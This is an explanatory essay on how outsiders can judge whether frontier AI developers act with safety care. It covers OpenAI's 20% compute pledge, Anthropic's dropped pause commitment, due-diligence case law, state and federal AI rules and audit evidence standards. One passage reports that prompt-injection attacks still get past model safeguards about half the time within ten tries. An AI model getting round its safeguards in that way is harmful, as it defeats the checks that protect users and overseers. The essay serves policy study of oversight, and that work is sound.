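# Evidence of safety due diligence: what shows that an AI developer acts with care

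## What is safety due diligence, and why is a statement of effort not enough?

Due diligence is the care that a responsible party must take to prevent harm, and observers judge it by what the party did, not only by whether harm occurred. The term is most familiar from company takeovers, where a buyer inspects the accounts before paying, but the idea also applies to factories, aircraft and medicines. In artificial intelligence, it mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies publish policies, announce budgets and say that they take safety seriously. Outsiders want to know whether the companies do what they describe, whether those measures keep working, and whether they make anyone safer.

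A duty of care requires a developer to act carefully, not to guarantee results. A careful developer might test a model for months, and a week after release a user might still find a way around its safeguards that no tester had thought of. A careless developer might skip the tests and cause no harm because nobody happened to try to misuse the model. Anyone who looked only at the harm would rank the careless developer higher. Intentions don't settle the matter either, since people at the careless company may worry about safety every day, so care has to be judged by conduct. Courts have their own standards for how much care is enough, but applying any of them requires evidence of what the company did.

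A statement of effort does not supply that evidence. It describes intentions, policies or resources, but gives outsiders no way to check what the company did or whether it worked. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports one example, in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told US senators that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process". This may well be true, but nobody outside OpenAI could show it to be false, because the statement doesn't specify any protocol or any result that a protocol has to achieve.

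### Five things a company can point to

A developer can offer roughly five kinds of evidence that it acts with care, ranging from what it intends to do to what happens in the world. Evidence of one kind does not fully establish the next.

1. Declared intent: policies, frameworks and promises. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before. The frameworks describe tests and safeguards that the developers "intend to implement". A framework leaves open whether anybody has the staff, the equipment or the authority to carry it out.

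2. Resources committed: money, people, or compute, meaning the processing capacity of the specialised chips on which AI research runs. A developer might reserve a share of its chips for safety research. The reservation leaves open whether researchers used the chips, and on what.

3. Activity carried out: evaluations run, models reviewed, hours that testers spent attacking a system. Activity leaves open whether the work could have found the problem. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it logs changes to its safety policy, preserves an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests took place, but a low score might have reflected weak questioning and not a weak model. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate low.

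4. Measured performance of controls. A control is a procedure or technical safeguard meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. One measure of performance is how often attackers get past it. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards, has fallen slightly over time, but that attackers with ten tries still succeed about half the time. Unlike a count of tests, this number can embarrass the company that publishes it. It leaves open how the safeguards fare outside the test. Bengio and colleagues find important gaps in the evidence on that point, partly because models change too fast for anyone to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

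5. Outcomes: accidents, thefts, misuse, or their absence. These are what people care about in the end, but they reveal little about their own causes. A quiet year may follow from good controls, from a lack of determined attackers, or from models too weak to do much damage.

A company may therefore have plenty of one kind of evidence and none of the next. Two promises, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, ran into difficulty well before anyone could ask whether a control worked.

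### OpenAI's 20% compute pledge

OpenAI made the promise in its post *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). It announced a new team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The pledge was unusually concrete for a statement of this type because it gave a percentage, a purpose and a timeframe.

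OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team had never received anything close to the promised share. They said it had a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that the leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Leike on social media. They thanked him and wrote that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

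One of Kahn's sources added that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the last. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have supplied only 3% to 6% by July 2026 and left the other 14% to 17% for the final year, so nobody could prove a breach before July 2027. OpenAI also promised a share of only the compute it had secured by July 2023, so if its total compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

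In a US Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment, what steps it would take to do so, and, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was actually devoting to safety research. Bloomberg reported Kwon's reply that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Altman made a similar promise in a post quoted by NDTV, of at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". Bloomberg's account of Kwon's reply includes no figure for compute already used.

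OpenAI had some ground for denying that the compute belonged to one team, because it had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. Extending the promise to safety work in general is harder to reconcile with the original post, where OpenAI described the new effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. Under the wider description, compute spent on making ChatGPT safer could count toward the promise.

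The evidence against OpenAI has limits too. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and they disagreed about when the shortages began. But they agreed on the central point, and Leike complained of shortages under his own name. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the team did not get 20%. It is much less clear whether OpenAI broke the literal terms of its pledge, mainly because those terms were vague.

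### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which the policy called an AI Safety Level. The original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models outpace its safeguards.

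Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the promise had always allowed exceptions. At first, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

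Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, governments had moved slowly, in a political climate that favoured competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels alone. Williams and Freund set out the underlying strategic argument that a developer which stops while others carry on loses its place at the frontier to less responsible rivals, and with it its ability to do safety research. They also report the argument that Anthropic had a motive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold,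 since crossing one would trigger very burdensome measures.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises to grade its own progress toward them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outsiders review only in certain circumstances.

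Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that people had relied on the pledge and that breaking it would make later trust and coordination harder, though it says announcing the change was far better than silently breaking the commitment later. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka still thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company to answer for having made the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, said he had never given the policy any credence. Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, but maintained that the new commitments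 are meaningful because they bring more verifiable transparency.

Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first and more favourably later. They preferred candour about constraints to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep, and they had thought a pause unlikely anyway. But they worried that the company would now find it easier to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, that competitors would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would be evaluating its own work.

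The disagreement is partly about the word "commitment", and there the critics have the stronger argument, because a company that lets its staff describe a policy as binding cannot fairly fall back on the footnotes. But the pledge was always weak evidence of care, because nobody can verify a promise about a future emergency before the emergency comes. Anthropic's declared intent changed sharply when it removed the pledge in February 2026, but Williams and Freund note that it lowered none of the safeguards already in force. According to Anthropic's log, the company added a clarification in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Outsiders cannot hold the company to this, because it creates no obligation to pause.

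### What statements are still good for

Published statements are still useful because others can check a company's conduct against them. The senators could ask OpenAI for a percentage because OpenAI had published one, and its failure to supply a figure for actual use was more informative than silence from a company without a pledge would have been.

A standard can also influence the company that wrote it. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build stronger filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which is plausible. In October 2024 it checked its conduct against the first version of the policy and, according to its log, reported several shortfalls. Its latest evaluations had come three days after the three-month interval that the policy allowed. It had changed some test tasks without updating the policy, and one set of evaluations was not designed to establish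 the safety margin that the policy required. It also reported the weak questioning of models described earlier.

Anthropic could report a three-day delay only because it had set a three-month interval in writing. The delay was probably the least important item on the list, and the weak questioning mattered more, though the policy had no such simple test for it. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing had led to poor evaluations. This may have been sensible, but it also shows the limit of a standard whose author can rewrite it. The public log of versions helps because a reader can at least see what changed and when.

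### A running example

A fictional developer makes the definite claim that it never puts a model version to use, inside or outside the company, without a dangerous-capability review. The review checks whether that version could give serious help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The claim covers internal use because the developer's own engineers use new versions before customers do. The company decides to put a version to use 2,000 times a year, or about eight times every working day.

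The review is a control. The written rule that requires it is declared intent, the reviewers' salaries are resources, and the finished reviews are activity. None of these establishes operating effectiveness, meaning that the control worked as designed throughout the period, including when a release was late.

The developer needs indicators to monitor the control. An indicator is a quantity that people track because they think it reveals the state of something harder to observe. An obvious one here is the share of versions that had a completed review before their first use. If the share is 99%, 20 versions a year went into use before their review was complete, and the claim is false. The claim holds only at 100%, and even then the reviews may have been too shallow to find anything.

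So far the developer is reporting on itself. Assurance is an evidence-based conclusion, reached by someone other than the responsible party, that raises others' confidence in a claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot provide assurance about AI developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors with secure access to non-public information. They also warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. A month after the auditor leaves, the fictional developer has some 170 new decisions that the auditor never saw.

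A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Here the argument would need to establish at least that every version is reviewed before anyone uses it, that the review would reveal any dangerous capability, and that a version found dangerous stays out of use until the company has dealt with the danger. The developer has asserted only that every version gets a review. It could review all 2,000 versions, find ten of them dangerous, and put all ten to use without breaking its word.

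## What does the law ask a company to show?

Courts and regulators had to distinguish safeguards that worked from those that existed only on paper long before anyone built a frontier model. A company that has polluted a river or injured a worker can usually produce a policy against doing so, and a judge then has to decide whether the policy made any difference. Judges and prosecutors have developed tests that vary a good deal in strictness. Under most of them, they look for a system that could have prevented the harm and for evidence that somebody made sure it worked.

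### A proper system, and steps to make it work

The Canadian city of Sault Ste. Marie hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish, and pollution from the dump reached nearby waters. Ontario prosecuted both the city and the contractor. In *R v Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada recognised strict liability offences as a class between crimes that require a guilty mind and offences that allow no excuse. The prosecutor must prove only that the prohibited act happened. The accused can then escape conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care.

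When an employee committed the act, the employer must show that it established a proper system to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to ensure that the system operated effectively. A manual helps show that a proper system existed but does almost nothing to prove that it operated. The city had offered no evidence of due diligence at its trial, where the parties had argued about other things, so the Court left that question to a new trial.

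A later Ontario case, *R v Bata Industries* (1992), gives a better idea of which evidence works. Ontario prosecuted a shoe manufacturer and three of its directors over leaking drums of chemical waste. The court acquitted the chairman, who visited the site only once or twice a year but had put an experienced manager in charge and responded when anyone brought him an environmental problem. It convicted the company's president and the manager responsible for the plant, both of whom had known about the drums and acted too slowly. All three worked under the same environmental policy, so the court distinguished them by what each man had known and what he had then done.

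Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, a template that most of the country's states and territories have adopted, turns this sort of reasoning into a list. Section 27 gives each officer of a business, which roughly means its directors and most senior managers, a personal duty of due diligence. Officers must take reasonable steps to:

- keep their knowledge of health and safety up to date;
- understand the operations of the business and their hazards;
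- ensure that the business has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to control the risks;
- ensure that it has processes for receiving information about incidents and hazards and responding in time;
- ensure that it has, and carries out, processes for meeting its legal duties;
- verify that the business provides and uses those resources and processes.

The duty to verify is the unusual part. An officer who approves a budget, appoints a safety manager and reads a reassuring report every month has done much of what the list requires, but may still not know whether anyone follows the procedures. Officers can also breach the duty even when no accident has occurred.

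New Zealand has a nearly identical duty, and in 2024 the Auckland District Court convicted Tony Gibson, a former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, of breaching it. A falling container had killed a stevedore, Pala'amo Kalati, on a night shift in 2020. The port had safety staff, audits and a rule to keep workers clear of operating cranes, but people on the night shift didn't always follow the rule. The court accepted that the head of a large company has to delegate, but found that Gibson still needed a better way to learn how the work was done in practice, as opposed to how the documents described it. In the same year the District Court of New South Wales acquitted Mitchell Doble, the director of a transport company, but convicted the company. Doble could point to regular safety reports from his managers and to his own involvement in the workplace.

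The fictional developer's equivalent of the port's rule is the required review before use. To check that the developer follows it, an officer might choose some versions at random, including a few that went into use late on a Friday, and compare the time of each version's review with the time of its first use.

### What a board has to know

Delaware's company law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, demands much less of directors. The leading case is *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care business, had paid about $250 million after federal investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the problem. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that can alert them to such problems. They become personally liable only for a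 sustained or systematic failure to do so.

Caremark's directors had fairly good evidence of care. The company had written guidance on contracts with doctors, staff training and a compliance plan, and its outside auditor had found no material weakness in its controls. Chancellor Allen thought the shareholders would probably have lost, and he approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors fail in their duty of oversight if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

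For two decades hardly any of these claims got past the first stage, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) did. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company pointed to its food-safety manuals and to government inspections of its plants. According to the shareholders, though, the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. Managers had received a series of worrying test results, but the minutes didn't show that the board had heard about them. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of a company that makes only ice cream must make some effort to oversee whether the ice cream is safe to eat. Managers' compliance with government rules did not show that the directors had made that effort.

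The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft in *In re Boeing* (2021), after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had an audit committee, but it focused mainly on financial risk. No committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the board had no regular channel for hearing employees' safety complaints. Managers briefed the directors on safety only when they chose to, often when discussing production schedules. The shareholders alleged that after the first crash the directors treated it mainly as a publicity problem and accepted management's assurance that the aircraft was safe. The court allowed the claim to proceed on the grounds that the board had no system for overseeing safety and that it ignored the warning from the first crash.

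Neither case went to trial. The judges had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, and the defendants later settled, for $60 million at Blue Bell and $237.5 million at Boeing. But the cases show that a board's minutes can be important evidence. The lack of any recorded discussion of safety over several years supported the inference that none had taken place. The duty requires only effort and good faith, so a board that created a mediocre safety committee and read its reports would probably not be liable to its shareholders, even if the public were harmed.

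### Three questions about a compliance programme

The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) guides prosecutors when they decide whether to charge a company for its employees' crimes. They ask whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to function, and whether it works in practice. The guidance tells prosecutors to watch for a "paper program", but adds that one crime does not prove a programme worthless. It also tells them to ask how the company tests its controls and what it changed after the tests.

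Morgan Stanley is the best-known company to benefit. Garth Peterson, one of its managing directors in China, pleaded guilty in 2012 to conspiring to evade the bank's internal controls. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the bank and explained that the bank had trained Peterson on anti-corruption rules seven times and reminded him of them at least 35 times. These numbers only measure activity, and because Peterson ignored the reminders, they may not be strong evidence of care. The bank also had better evidence, since it monitored transactions, audited particular employees at random and itself reported Peterson's conduct to the government.

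The questions go beyond the Delaware duty because they cover design, resources and performance. But prosecutors do not normally ask them until they suspect a crime, and a company preparing to answer them may be tempted to collect whatever is easiest to count.

### When the whole industry lags behind

A company can also defend itself by saying it did what everyone else did. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Radio weather forecasts would have warned the crews in time, but neither tug had a working receiver. Other tugs that received the forecasts took shelter. Very few tug owners supplied radios then, so the owner could fairly say it had followed the custom of the trade.

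In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand rejected the excuse that a company had followed common practice. He accepted that such practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices. Courts must ultimately decide what care requires. The persuasive evidence was that radio receivers were available, cost little and had allowed other tug crews to avoid the same storm.

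By this reasoning, if the handful of frontier AI developers all skip a cheap and effective precaution, their agreement is little evidence of care. The case does not help much with precautions that are expensive or unproven, as many AI safety proposals are. For those, common practice may be the best evidence available, and a court would probably give it more weight.

### The AI rules

Rules written specifically for frontier developers rely heavily on documents that the developers write. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model, notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of serious incidents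 and send it regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to comply with the framework. The Act requires the framework to describe the developer's use of outside assessors but does not require an annual audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have tested whether the developer's precautions were adequate, since a developer could have fully followed its own policy and still broken the law. The governor signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the Act much closer to California's. The Act still requires safety incidents to be reported within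 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which explains a federal bill that would override parts of such laws, groups SB 315 with the California and New York Acts.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state designate private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers against them. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

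The European Union sets more substantive requirements. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025) offers them one way to show that they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. A company that signs must write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release, explaining why the risk is acceptable. In most cases it must also bring in independent external evaluators. At least once a year, the company must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The AI Office can question this self-assessment and, since August 2026, can enforce the Act's duties.

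### The FRONTIER Act bill

The most elaborate American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it was introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July and referred to two committees. The bill assigns the checks on compliance and adequacy to different people.

The compliance check applies to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. They must publish a framework, comply with it, and hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation, and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary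 and a redacted copy of the report.

The adequacy check applies only to "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each must retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and mitigations are good enough to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Its review includes models the developer uses only internally, and it reports at least every six months.

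If the verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must submit a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend development or use of the model. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days, according to Rep. Trahan's office, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

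Companies would write their own frameworks, but every framework would have to meet the government's minimum requirements. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue these requirements and would review them every year.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not yet signed on to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats had won both chambers in November's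 elections. If the present Congress ends in January without passing the bill, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### The White House Accord

Six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* with President Trump on 29 September 2026. As quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord has four layers. A company installs controls over its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

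As written, the design is respectable. The internal team resembles the Canadian requirement to make a system work, and the board committee is roughly what Blue Bell and Boeing lacked. But the document is a single page with no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which also quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing. The external auditor assesses whether safeguards operate as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do.

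The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Shared standards could help, but *The T.J. Hooper* is a reason not to treat them as the measure of care, particularly when companies write the standards they must meet. The FRONTIER Act bill has a milder form of this problem because it requires companies to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches, though the verifier and the government, through its minimum requirements, could demand more.

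| Rule and status | What the company must show | To whom | Who checks | Compliance or adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | A published framework, model reports, incidents, summaries of internal risk | Public; Office of Emergency Services | No required auditor; the Attorney General can sue | Compliance with its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | A published framework; incidents within 72 hours | Public; Department of Financial Services | State oversight office; the Attorney General can sue | Mainly compliance |
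| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | That it meets a private body's standards, if it seeks certification | The certifying body | Private body designated by the state | Adequacy under that body's standards |
| California AB 1405, introduced in 2025 | No new showing by developers; auditors enrol | State agency | State agency oversees the auditors | Neither; it concerns the auditors' conduct |
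| EU Code of Practice, voluntary route to meeting binding duties | A framework, and a report justifying the risk of each model | AI Office | The company, usually external evaluators, and the AI Office | Both |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 (bill) | That it substantially complied with its framework | Public, in redacted form; federal officials | Third-party auditor, every year | Compliance, above a government minimum |
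| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) | That its framework and practices reduce catastrophic risk enough | Commerce Department; public, in redacted form | Licensed private verifier, at least every six months | Adequacy, with conformance also reported |
| White House Accord, voluntary | That its controls work as intended | A committee of its own board | Internal team and external auditor | Operation against the company's own intentions |

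### Auditing a company against its own rules

The fictional developer would pass a compliance audit if its records showed a review before every first use, however shallow the reviews were. Someone assessing adequacy would have to check whether the reviews could detect a dangerous capability and how the company responded when they did.

There are still decent reasons to start with compliance. Two competent auditors should usually agree on whether a review took place before release, because that is a question of fact. Judging whether the review was good enough is harder because the science is still unsettled, as Bengio and colleagues found when they looked for evidence of how safeguards perform outside tests. A company also knows its own systems better than a legislator does and can revise its rules faster. Because it publishes the framework, outsiders can criticise the parts that are too weak.

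The opinion newsletter Amuse on X also raises a concern about competition. It warns that requirements modelled on the practices of today's leading laboratories could treat one way of working as the only responsible one. It recommends that the law state what an assessment must establish, let qualified assessors establish it in different ways, and require them to give written reasons whenever they reject a developer.

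A compliance test can encourage companies to write vague rules. A company that promises a review within 24 hours and misses the deadline has broken its framework, but one that promised a review "as appropriate" probably hasn't. If a breach carries a fine and a vague promise carries no penalty, a sensible lawyer will recommend the vague promise. An auditor checking only against Anthropic's written policy in 2024 would also have caught the late evaluations more easily than the weak questioning of models.

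Older law does not let a company choose its own test in this way. Under *Sault Ste. Marie*, the company's system has to be a proper one, and following a poor system faithfully is no defence. The Justice Department also asks about design before it asks about practice. A compliance audit is still worth having, because even an excellent policy protects nobody if it isn't followed. But the audit cannot support the claim that a developer is careful unless someone other than the developer has judged the policy.

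Congress seems to have moved in this direction during 2026. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act bill would have had licensed auditors check every six months whether large developers were following their own safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). By July, the proposal had the licensed bodies judge whether the plans were adequate, and compliance was checked in a separate annual audit.

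The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets a peculiar standard for adequacy. It counts mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $5 billion a year and a 10% yearly chance of causing a $40 billion disaster. The expected loss is $4 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes. The definition does not specify how to convert deaths into dollars, or whether it matters that the developer's customers receive the benefits while strangers bear the risk. Verifiers would have to propose their own methods when they applied for a licence, and much of the real standard would come from those proposals and from the Under Secretary's regulations.

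The bill's penalties also favour compliance over adequacy. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates section 4 and could owe up to $1 million a day. A very large developer with an inadequate framework faces the same daily penalty if it refuses to hire a verifier, withholds access or fails to respond to a report. Section 5 lists no penalty for a developer that fails to meet the adequacy standard. Regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances, and the Secretary could intervene if a catastrophe were imminent. Otherwise, a developer might receive several critical reports, respond to each by describing its plans, and pay no penalty.

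Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, named this as its priority for improvement. It wants the government to have tools for making companies close gaps early. This seems right. If failing the adequacy test had no consequence short of an emergency, the duty to pass it would be rather weak. The test would still produce useful information, because the verifier's findings go to the government and a redacted version goes to the public.

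The bill also leaves a gap in record-keeping. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. The bill requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years, but its sections on transparency and verification impose no general duty to record the reasons for releasing a model when the decision is made. The Boeing shareholders could build a case from minutes because boards routinely keep them. Without such a record, a verifier who arrives months after a release may have to rely on people's memories or on an explanation written after the question came up.

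### Private verifiers or a government agency

Even people who want someone to judge adequacy disagree about who should do it. Fathom argues for competing private verifiers licensed by the government. Because the technology moves faster than legislation, Fathom would rather set the goal in law, let verifiers improve their methods, and remove verifiers whose work fails in practice. OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first backing for a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

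Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Amuse on X reports his view that third-party audits alone are not enough. A government agency does not depend on the developer for fees, and it can use classified information about weapons and foreign attackers that a private auditor may never see. It can also refuse permission on its own authority, whereas a private auditor has to persuade someone else to act.

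The newsletter raises concerns about both arrangements. If only a few firms can do the work, they may take months to schedule an assessment, and a delay that a company with $5 billion in revenue can absorb might ruin a small laboratory. The FRONTIER Act bill would not require a small laboratory to use a verifier, which weakens this objection, though it would become stronger if Congress later lowered the thresholds. If many firms compete, developers may shop for an agreeable assessor. The bill bars payment that depends on the result of a compliance audit and leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to regulation.

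The bill's main deterrent to lax verifiers is the threat of losing their licence. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. It may also encourage long lists of recommendations, since verifiers are penalised for missing a weakness but not for recommending an unnecessary correction. Victims of a catastrophe would have little recourse against the verifier, because the bill protects it from lawsuits except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct.

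One weakness of government review is that the policy behind it can change quickly. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed a new order creating a voluntary framework for government review of models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). A developer that had built its procedures around one policy would have had to rebuild them within 17 months. A statute would be harder to undo, but the people running the agency would still change with the administration.

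Private verification has the same problem. The same Commerce Department would license the verifiers, approve their methods, set minimum requirements for their assessments and order extra ones when it saw a need. An Under Secretary who wanted lenient verifiers could license them. The two camps therefore differ less in practice than their slogans suggest, and mostly over who examines the model and who can stop its release. Congress could combine the two approaches by having private verifiers do the continuous work inside companies while a government team repeats some of their tests on the most dangerous capabilities. The bill already allows the Under Secretary to order an assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, although another private verifier might carry it out.

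## What makes one piece of evidence stronger than another?

The FRONTIER Act bill would have an auditor decide every year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. Even if a cooperative developer handed over thousands of pages, the auditor might be unable to tell. Accountants face the same problem because the companies they audit also supply most of the evidence, and their professional standards contain rules for judging it. Two especially useful standards are International Standard on Auditing 500, which Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes as *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023), Audit Evidence* (2023), and its American counterpart, *AS 1105*. The latter comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

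### Breaking up a claim

A company that reports $10 million of unpaid bills is claiming that the bills exist (existence or occurrence), that the list includes all of them (completeness), that the amounts are right (valuation or allocation), that the company owes them (rights and obligations), and that the accounts describe them properly (presentation and disclosure). Auditors call these claims assertions. The categories in parentheses are the PCAOB's, and it lets auditors use others if those would reveal the errors that matter. Each assertion needs its own evidence, since proof that a warehouse is full of goods does not show what the goods are worth.

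The fictional developer's claim that it never uses a version without a dangerous-capability review also breaks up into assertions:

- Reviewers really carried out the reviews on file.
- The developer's list of versions includes every version that anyone used.
- Each review ended before the version's first use.
- The version that reviewers tested is the version that went into use.
- The reviews could have found a dangerous capability, as the claim implies.

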